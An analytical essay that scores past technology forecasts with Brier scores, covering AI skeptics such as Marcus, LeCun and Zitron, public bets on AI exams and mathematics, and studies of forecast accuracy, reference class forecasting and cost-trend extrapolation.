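In April 2024, Gary Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against AI becoming smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept, and Marcus was right.

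Marcus's central argument is about pure scaling, the method of building ever larger models of the same kind and training them on more data. In February 2025 he wrote that about half a trillion dollars had gone into this premise, which he had long considered unlikely to succeed. In the same article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), he argued that scaling alone had not led to AGI. That claim was true, but it describes the past and isn't a forecast. The skeptics' case probably looked strongest six months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to a disappointed public and Fortune (2025) listed that disappointment and heavy spending on data centres as warning signs of a bubble.

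It looked much weaker a year later, at least on capability. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and the skeptic in the 2002 bet on pilotless airliners, had forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy," according to Todd. In July 2026 an AI model settled a problem that had been open since 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

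These results don't refute what Marcus said about scaling. Todd credits recent progress to bigger models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Only the first is pure scaling. Marcus may have been right that scaling alone was insufficient but wrong to infer that the results were far off. Dreyfus had made a similar mistake about the programs of the 1960s.

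Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, made the same kind of argument in a January 2022 podcast. He said everyone knows that pushing a table also moves the object on it, but no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Later chatbots easily predicted that the object would move, but many had also learned from images, so their success doesn't quite disprove his claim about text alone.

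His forecast from 2024 is more careful. He put human-level AI about a decade away, and AI Forecast Ledger lists it as pending.

### Zitron, graded by Luu

Ed Zitron, who writes about the technology industry and runs a public relations firm, is the AI skeptic Luu has seen people cite most. Luu concludes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron has been wrong on "roughly everything".

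Some of Zitron's claims were clearly wrong. Google set a target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025. Zitron said the target was so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive over it, but Gemini reached 750 million users. He also said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company." Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

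Zitron made a broader technical claim in 2024, quoted by the Hacker News user simianwords: "I see no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more." (Transformers are the type of neural network behind most chatbots.) The claim covers only what he could see and has no deadline, but later models could do a great deal more.

Luu's method has weaknesses. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, checked the original posts and graded them alone. He expects that his article contains errors. He also left out claims he considered untestable or too obvious to count, including Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had quoted only the first half and marked it wrong, but OpenAI did raise the money, so the full prediction was right. It should count even though it was easy, because several of Collins's easy predictions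 were counted.

Zitron's record would be poor even with a few such additions. The 90/10 convention favors him, because it counts his most scornful remarks as only 90% confident.

### Bets with written terms

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm. At the time, Caplan's public betting record was what a Metaculus announcement called an "unbroken winning streak reaching back nearly two decades." His reason for the bet, given in Caplan (2023), *AI Bet!*, was that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time.

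The terms are much better than those of most forecasts. Caplan grades the AI's exams on the same scale he uses for his students, the AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Barnett can appeal to another economist.

Two months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023). He wondered whether the model had seen his answers during training, though friends assured him it hadn't. GPT-4 then got another A on a new midterm, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

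Caplan has effectively lost, but he didn't concede in March 2023, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The bet formally runs until 2029. If he loses, his original forecast, taken as a 5% chance for the AI, will score a poor 0.90, and the revision he made within three months will score about 0.01 or 0.02.

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon be better than people at everything. The discussion led to a bet over whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

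Enthusiasts can claim victory too soon. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that image generators would be able to follow five complicated descriptions within three years. Three months later he announced that he had won, but readers objected, and a team of professional image raters agreed with them. The bet's judge ruled in his favour in June 2025 (Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025)).

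| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2024: AI not smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Right | 0.01 |
| Marcus, 2025: Schmidt's forecast on mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None stated | AI solved famous open problems in 2026 | Wrong, not scored |
| LeCun, 2022: no model will learn from text that objects move with a table | None | Chatbots answer correctly | Wrong, not scored |
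| LeCun, 2024: human-level AI about a decade away | About 2034 | Open | – |
| Zitron: Gemini won't reach 500 million users | End of 2025 | 750 million | 0.81 |
| Zitron: no realistic buyer for Cursor | None | Sold for $60 billion | Wrong, not scored |
| Zitron: OpenAI collapses or raises much more money | Two years | Raised the money | 0.01 |
| Caplan, 2023: AI won't get five As in six exams | January 2029 | Formally open | – |

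### Where the skeptics were right

Skeptics have been right that models would keep making mistakes. Luu had ChatGPT and Claude check his article on Zitron. They found real errors, and he thought such checks had become far more useful in a year, but ChatGPT also reported jokes as factual mistakes. The agents at Meta caused much more serious problems.

The skeptics have also been right so far that the wider economy would change slowly. In April 2026 Marcus gave Fortune readers "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)". That headline can't be scored because "yet" sets no date, but a forecast of mass unemployment by 2026 would have been wrong.

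### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He wrote that someone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would "have done pretty well."

By the measure used for *AI 2027*, that means events moved at 33–100% of the pace leaders promised, a range that includes the scenario's 65–90%.

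Todd includes his own failed forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI passed that score by the end of 2025. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. That forecast scores 0.86 if the proofs count now.

His choice of questions favours his conclusion, though, because most are about mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced fastest. By contrast, Epoch AI thought the median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey mostly looked "pretty good".

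The comparison with company leaders is the weakest part of the ranking. Experts and superforecasters answered fixed questions with numbers, but the leaders made scattered public remarks, so their rank depends on which remarks a grader remembers. Amodei's remarks on code and Schmidt's on mathematics make the leaders look good, but Musk's on superhuman AI do not.

The rule of six to 18 months also has a problem with its upper limit, because Todd looked at about 18 months of progress. If a leader promised something in six months and it takes three years, it won't have happened yet, so the delay can't lengthen the range. A fair estimate would have to follow every promise until it came true or clearly failed.

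In 2019, Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2020. Even tripling that wait would have meant expecting them by 2022, and the promised million still aren't on the road.

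## The six cases together, and larger samples of forecasts

The table below shows the average score of the forecasts already graded, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Forecasters who gave a probability of 10% or less count as skeptics, since a flat "won't" is scored as 10%. A range means the verdict depends on how one reads the forecasts.

| Technology and kind of claim | Skeptics | Enthusiasts | Better score |
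|---|---|---|---|
| Genome sequencing, speed and cost (capability) | 0.81 (1) | 0.01–0.49 (5) | Enthusiasts |
| Genomic medicine (deployment and consequences) | – | 0.37 (9) | – |
| Protein folding, IBM's computer (capability) | – | 0.41 (2) | – |
| Fusion, breakeven and test machines (capability) | – | 0.81 (6) | – |
| Fusion, power plants (deployment) | 0.01 (4) | 0.81 (2) | Skeptics |
| Molecular nanotechnology | – | – | – |
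| Self-driving cars (deployment) | 0.14–0.41 (6) | 0.58–0.81 (7) | Skeptics |
| AI, due by 2021 (mostly capability) | 0.01 (1) | 0.81 (7) | Skeptics |
| AI, due after 2021 (capability) | 0.72 (6) | – | – |
| AI, due after 2021 (deployment) | 0.41 (2) | 0.81 (1) | Skeptics |
| All | 0.34–0.42 (20) | 0.54–0.65 (39) | Skeptics |

Two groups of AI forecasts are missing here. The 2022 tournament's figures for benchmark scores are left out because they used thresholds that were not set in advance. The 2016 survey's forecasts are left out because the check of that survey rounded probabilities down, so some forecasts listed as 10% were originally higher.

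Skeptics scored better than enthusiasts overall, but both groups did worse than the Brier score of 0.25 they would have gotten by always saying 50%. Skeptics were right on 10 to 12 of 20 forecasts, and enthusiasts on 8 to 13 of 39.

The skeptics' advantage comes from forecasts about deployment and consequences, where they averaged 0.14–0.28 against 0.52–0.60 for enthusiasts. On capability, skeptics averaged 0.64 and enthusiasts 0.57–0.69, so neither side did clearly better. But the enthusiasts' capability forecasts are mainly about fusion and early AI, while six of the skeptics' eight are about recent AI. Five of those six concern two results, a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad and a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Two of the five came from Christiano and Todd, whom few people would call AI skeptics.

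| Change to the calculation | Skeptics | Enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out genomics | 0.32–0.40 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Leave out fusion | 0.43–0.53 | 0.47–0.60 |
| Leave out self-driving cars | 0.43 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Leave out AI | 0.16–0.30 | 0.47–0.60 |
| Count "will" as 75% and "won't" as 25% | 0.34–0.39 | 0.40–0.46 |

Without the fusion case, the ranges overlap and the skeptics' lead could disappear. Leaving out AI increases the lead from about 0.2 to about 0.3, while leaving out protein folding or nanotechnology changes almost nothing. The 75/25 convention narrows the lead but doesn't reverse it.

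The six technologies are also famous cases, so the table can't show how often skeptics and enthusiasts are right in general. Several researchers have graded larger sets of forecasts.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (remarkable and fulfilled) to 5 (absurd). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

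About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright suggested that steadily rising performance and falling costs were already visible in computing by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

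Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts on their first list. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five." The top of that range is odds of five to one, a probability of 5/6, or 83%, so they must have given the first list more than that. If they gave each forecast on it 90%, a hit rate of 45% produces a Brier score of 0.45.

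The rating scale's "not yet" category counted as a miss, so a forecast would have failed if the innovation arrived in 2001. Muehlhauser also had no 1967 poll of other experts to use as a baseline.

### Methods and time horizons

The US Defense Department paid for a study of a much wider range of technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. The first round of the project checked 310 forecasts, and a 2012 extension checked 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology*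 (2026).

The researchers counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

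Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, suggests that experts were not best at predicting whether something would happen. Analysts checked 423 forecasts from 16 documents, all made at least ten years ahead and covering subjects such as population and energy as well as technology.

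| Method | Came true within the window | Happened at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 49% | 67% |
| Expert opinion | 17% | 33% |
| Random guess | 21% | – |

Among the methods with more than eight forecasts, expert opinion did worst on both measures. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general. When events the experts predicted did happen, they happened on average about six years early.

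The statistical test doesn't show that expert opinion beat random guessing, though Mullins concluded that every method did. The test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that isn't evidence that the method was better. Time horizon no longer mattered in the follow-up, where success rates were 33–37% at every horizon. The window in which a forecast counts as correct grows with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one.

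Both studies found that predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early. This does not necessarily contradict the complaint that enthusiasts expect things too soon, because researchers can only measure a timing error if the event has happened. In the 2018 study, that excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts. Some of those events may still happen, and if they do, nearly all of their predicted dates will have been too early.

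### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti judged long-range forecasting much more favourably. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a military adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were only partly right. The mean grade was 0.76 out of 1. If each forecast had been made with 90% confidence, that would give a Brier score of about 0.20.

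The test was easier than the one Fye and colleagues used. A forecast counted as true if any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or started using it experimentally. It also counted if the system arrived early. The result is therefore evidence about capability claims, but little evidence about deployment or exact dates. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifiers such as "it is possible," so some sources got credit for predictions they hadn't firmly made.

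Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright had found a similar split, and Fye and colleagues found better results for computers and robots. Fusion fits this pattern, but the early AI forecasts don't, because they were about computers and still failed. Forecasters had a long trend in computing power to follow, but no comparable measure of progress towards general intelligence.

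### Two readings of the futurists

Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that people often dismiss theories about the long-run future because past forecasters did badly. He had a stake in whether their record was really that poor, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. For his test of that record, Arb Research searched about a third of the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions. The graders also rated how hard each prediction was, from those already widely known to those that no trend suggested.

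Of their predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky found Asimov's successes impressive because many were detailed and not obvious. He thought little of Heinlein's successes, some of which were predictions that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He called the three writers "mediocre" as a group, but not hopeless. He also argued that current AI forecasts deserve more trust than the writers' predictions because people have put much more work into them. His argument sounds reasonable, but the writers' records provide no evidence for or against it.

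Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found none with a good record. He put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, Kaku's at 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others had been too vague to grade or had mostly written about dates still far off. For comparison, he added people he remembered as accurate, which he admits could bias the results. He put one of them, Caplan, at 100%. Caplan had mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones, an approach that later failed him on AI.

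Luu thinks the futurists did badly because they applied a few big ideas to every subject and didn't study their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. The actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The more accurate forecasters in Luu's comparison usually knew their subject in depth.

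Luu's main objection to kinder assessments is that they grade too generously. He applies this to the volunteers' grades that Karnofsky relied on when he placed Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine." But Luu's own figures depend on a single grader. The two also chose different kinds of people. Karnofsky's Asimov and Clarke were famous for their fiction, while most of Luu's futurists were famous for their forecasts, and bold forecasts attract more attention than careful ones.

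### When caution failed: the cost of solar power

Cautious forecasts about solar power were badly wrong. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared two ways of forecasting the cost of six energy technologies: asking experts for estimates and ranges, and extending past costs with a simple model that used only data available at the time. They checked both against actual costs in 2019.

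Some of the models used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed share r each time total production doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 20%, five doublings cut the cost by 67%. Other models used a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

The models' middle estimates were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Despite their worse record, the experts were still more confident about 2030, generally giving narrower ranges than the models.

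In an interview with Quartz, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested that the experts were cautious partly because they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that fast. An 80% fall takes only about 15% a year (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). *Clean technology cost projections*, published in October 2025, describes many forecasts as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

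These six technologies aren't a fair sample of all technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers one particular period and that the costs of the technologies it studies are correlated. Government support helped many of them at once. The 2022 tournament's forecasters overestimated clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so more cautious forecasts would have been more accurate for those two. For 2030, the models forecast lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, which factories can make in large numbers, but higher costs for less modular ones. A fusion plant would be much harder to mass-produce than a solar panel.

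### Too few forecasts of "won't"

None of the large technology samples contains enough explicit "won't happen" forecasts to compare skeptics with enthusiasts properly. All 100 forecasts that Albright's panel graded were positive. Kahn and Wiener had also listed ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, "or perhaps ever," but the panel didn't grade those. Only five of Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts were negative, and all five came from the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. For instance, he expected that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two of the other sources predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Even if all five were right, the sample is so small that O'Hanlon's underlying accuracy could plausibly be as low as 48%.

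One way around the shortage is to imagine someone who denied every forecast in a sample with 90% confidence.

| Sample | Share right | Score of the forecasts at 90% | Score for denying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, graded by Albright's panel | 45% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Technology forecasts in the study by Mullins | 37% | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 76% | 0.20 | 0.62 |
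| Asimov | About 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Heinlein | About 35% | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Kaku, graded by Luu | 3% | 0.79 | 0.03 |

A skeptic who denied every forecast would score well against Kaku and badly against the military forecasters, so the result depends largely on the choice of enthusiasts. But real skeptics choose which forecasts to deny, and the table can't show whether they choose well.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, made a more direct comparison using predictions by Americans. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true. Predictions about technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change, and expertise helped little, if at all. Expecting no change is close to skepticism,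 but it isn't the same as predicting that a specific invention won't arrive by a specific date.

A 1981 study that Kott and Perconti describe had a better design. It predicted that nine developments in mental health care would occur by 2011 and that nine others wouldn't, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. But the study was small and covered health care rather than technology in general.

A proper test would need many more forecasts. Suppose skeptics are really right 60% of the time and enthusiasts 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a grader needs about this many independent forecasts from each side:

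n ≈ 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The six cases supply only 20 scored forecasts from skeptics, and many of those depend on the same few events.

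## Which reference classes would have predicted the reversals

A count of past forecasts helps only if one knows which forecasts to include. Someone judging the genome project in 1986 could have expected delay by comparing it with other expensive government projects, or early success by comparing it with other laboratory methods that were quickly getting faster.

### What happened to similar projects

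In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

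Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was about as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

In what Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the *inside view*, a forecaster looks at the details of the project. In the *outside view*, the forecaster looks at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases, which makes their plans too optimistic.

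The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

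Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, so a planner with a $1 billion estimate should start from about $1.45 billion. The average overrun was 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads. Cost forecasts hadn't become more accurate in 70 years, and none of the several hundred transport forecasts Flyvbjerg had reviewed used a reference class. The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004.

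Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figures was "surely a fluke" and doesn't count as evidence for the method. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology. Both limits matter here because reversals often involve unfamiliar technologies doing something unprecedented.

### Reference class tennis

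Every case belongs to many classes, and the classes can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it also affects the other theories of probability that are informative enough to guide decisions. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2013) gives no formula for choosing a class and calls the choice a matter of "both art and science."

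*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, such as a hospital with thousands of patients, but can't solve it for an individual case. Technology forecasters are usually dealing with an individual case.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Fox's comparison had worked because other curriculum teams were the obvious class. When no class is obvious, he argued, people choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

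Hanson proposed collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how often they came true. Yudkowsky objected that anyone choosing that class would already have a good idea of the count. In his reply, Hanson (2005) agreed that people can bias a result by throwing out cases, but he thought the inside view was so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement."

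Yudkowsky later called the dispute "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. One commenter had compared forecasts of a technological singularity with religious beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry, and extrapolated that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, which suggest that anyone expecting things to continue much as before will look foolish. The three classes lead to different forecasts, and the method provides no way to choose among them.

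He did accept the outside view for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier assignments. Homework provides many similar cases with similar causes, which the arrival of a new technology rarely does.

Using many reference classes and reporting the whole range partly solves the tennis problem. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of classes for the risk that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070, with estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is too wide to settle much, but it shows which comparisons someone has to rely on to reach a very high or very low number.

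### Seven questions with deadlines

Old cases can show how much the choice of class would have mattered. Each question below has a fixed starting date and a deadline.

| Starting date | Question | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Will a fusion experiment reach breakeven? | 1996 | No |
| 1986 | Will someone sequence the human genome, by the public project's standard? | 2006 | Yes, 2003 |
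| 1986 | Will someone build an assembler? | 2006 | No |
| 2004 | Will a car drive itself in ordinary traffic, with a person ready to take over? | 2014 | Yes, 2010 |
| 2010 | Will the best group's median CASP score reach 90? | 2020 | Yes, 2020 |
| 2015 | Will driverless taxis serve the public in ten US cities? | 2020 | No |
| 2022 | Will AI reach gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad? | 2025 | Yes, 2025 |

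Each of six rules assigns a probability to every question.

| Rule | Probability | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Promised technology | 40% for everything | Slightly under half of past technology predictions came true |
| Large engineering project | 20% for a big, expensive project, otherwise 40% | Big projects usually overrun |
| Measured trend | 80% if the trend reaches the target in time, 20% if it falls short, 40% if there is no trend | Steady trends often continue |
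| Cheap trials | 80% if a trial is cheap and easy to score automatically, otherwise 20% | People can try many ideas and keep what works |
| Building and approval | 20% if the result needs a new kind of large machine or a safety regulator's permission, otherwise 80% | Both take years, and either can stop a project |
| No change | 20% for everything | Most things change little in a few years |

Only the 40% is based on counts of past forecasts, by Wise and by Fye and colleagues. The 80% and 20% are guesses, and every rule uses them so that none can score better just by having more extreme probabilities. Flyvbjerg's figures show that large projects cost more and attract fewer users than planned, but don't include the share that finish on time.

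A formula can replace a missing count, but it may give silly answers. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n years of failure, the chance of success within the next k years is:

k / (n + k + 1)

In 1986 nobody had spent a year trying to build Drexler's assembler, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 20/21 (95%) chance of an assembler by 2006. Tom Davidson, who adapted the rule for a 2021 report on AI for Open Philanthropy, rejected the plain version because it gives a 50% chance of success on the first try.

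Strictly speaking, only the first two rules use reference classes. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained that people use the term "outside view" loosely. He had heard it applied to eight different things, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

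Kokotajlo complained that people were borrowing the good reputation of reference class forecasting for methods that hadn't earned it. He didn't object to any of these methods, but he wanted people to name the one they were using. By that standard, "measured trend" is trend extrapolation, and "no change" is close to what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. The rules about trials and approval are hunches that nobody has yet checked against a large set of cases.

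### How wrong a trend can be

Trend extrapolation is the best tested of these methods, at least for costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each possible year in the past, they projected costs forward at the average rate of the previous five yearly changes and compared the projections with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead.

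Their basic formula for the typical error is:

error = K × √[(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)]

K measures how much the rate of change varies from year to year, m is the number of past yearly changes, and t is the number of years ahead. The error is in natural logarithms, so 0.69 means being wrong by a factor of two. The error grows with t because yearly deviations from the trend accumulate. The t²/m term appears because the forecaster has to estimate the trend, and even a small error in that estimate makes the forecast more wrong with each year ahead.

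The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well. Progress was slightly slower than the trends predicted more than 11 years ahead, although they had fewer forecasts that long to check.

Forecast errors differ widely between technologies. For solar panels, K is 0.15 and the record has 33 yearly changes, so the basic formula predicts that a ten-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.75. For DNA sequencing, K is 0.83 and the record has only 12 changes, so the factor is about 50. Technologies that improve faster generally have less predictable costs.

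Because the fall in sequencing costs slowed, the 2001–2011 trend's forecast of about 40 cents per genome in 2022 was more than a thousand times too low. Even so, the formula gives about a 5% chance of a cost at least as high as the real one, or about 11% after allowing for runs of good and bad years. The forecaster's mistake would have been to quote 40 cents without the range.

Farmer and Lafond used the full records to choose their 53 technologies. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power, without those records, could not have known to exclude it. Experts did no better, and their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

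Forecasts based on production are not much of an independent check on forecasts based on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's law and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

### How the rules scored

An answer of 80% or 20% scores 0.04 if it is on the correct side of 50% and 0.64 if it isn't. An answer of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happened and 0.16 if it didn't.

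| Case | Happened | Promised technology | Large project | Measured trend | Cheap trials | Building and approval | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, 1976 | No | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sequencing, 1986 | Yes | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Assemblers, 1986 | No | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Driving, 2004 | Yes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
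| Protein structure, 2010 | Yes | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Driving, 2015 | No | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| AI mathematics, 2022 | Yes | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| **Mean Brier score** | | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

The two real reference classes both scored slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Their probabilities never go above 40%, so they wouldn't have predicted any of the four successes. But a forecaster who used them wouldn't have ruled the successes out. In 2022 superforecasters and experts both put the olympiad gold medal below 10% and scored worse than 0.80. Someone who knew nothing about AI and said 40% would have scored 0.36. This supports Hanson's point about crude outside views, at least for that question.

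"No change" did worst, partly because the seven cases include so many surprises. Four of the seven events happened, while only 37% of the forecasts in Mullins's study came true. In a sample like Mullins's, always answering 20% would score about 0.26.

#### Where trends worked and failed

The trend rule got sequencing right because a forecaster didn't need to know the growth rate precisely. Even from Gilbert's slow starting rate, sequencing would have finished by 2006 with any doubling time up to two and a quarter years.

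The same reasoning failed for fusion. Extending the growth in tokamaks' fusion power from the early 1970s gives about 400 megawatts by 1996, far more than the 25 or so that JET would have needed to break even, though someone in 1976 would have seen only the early part of that trend. Because the growth stopped in the 1990s, a forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have been further off than one who did so in 1976.

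The reversal in protein structure prediction was in the opposite direction, since flat scores had suggested failure until 2018. A flat trend shows that current methods have stalled, but it is weak evidence about whether someone will find a better one.

The olympiad counts as a success for the trend rule only because the MATH benchmark, where the best score had just jumped, was used as a substitute. AI had no long record at the olympiad itself. Without the substitute, the rule would have given a forecast of 40%, and its mean score would be 0.34 instead of 0.29.

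### A winner picked after the race

"Building and approval" gave the right direction in all seven cases. It also separates the two questions about driving, because in 2004 engineers could put a computer in an existing car and keep a person at the wheel, but a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs permission to operate. A plausible reason the rule works is that safety trials take time, even with AI and plenty of money.

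That perfect record deserves suspicion because anyone who chooses these rules today already knows how the seven cases ended. Guessing yes or no by coin toss would get at least six of the seven right about 6% of the time (8/128). Someone who tried 20 rules no better than a coin toss would have a 72% chance of finding at least one that did this well.

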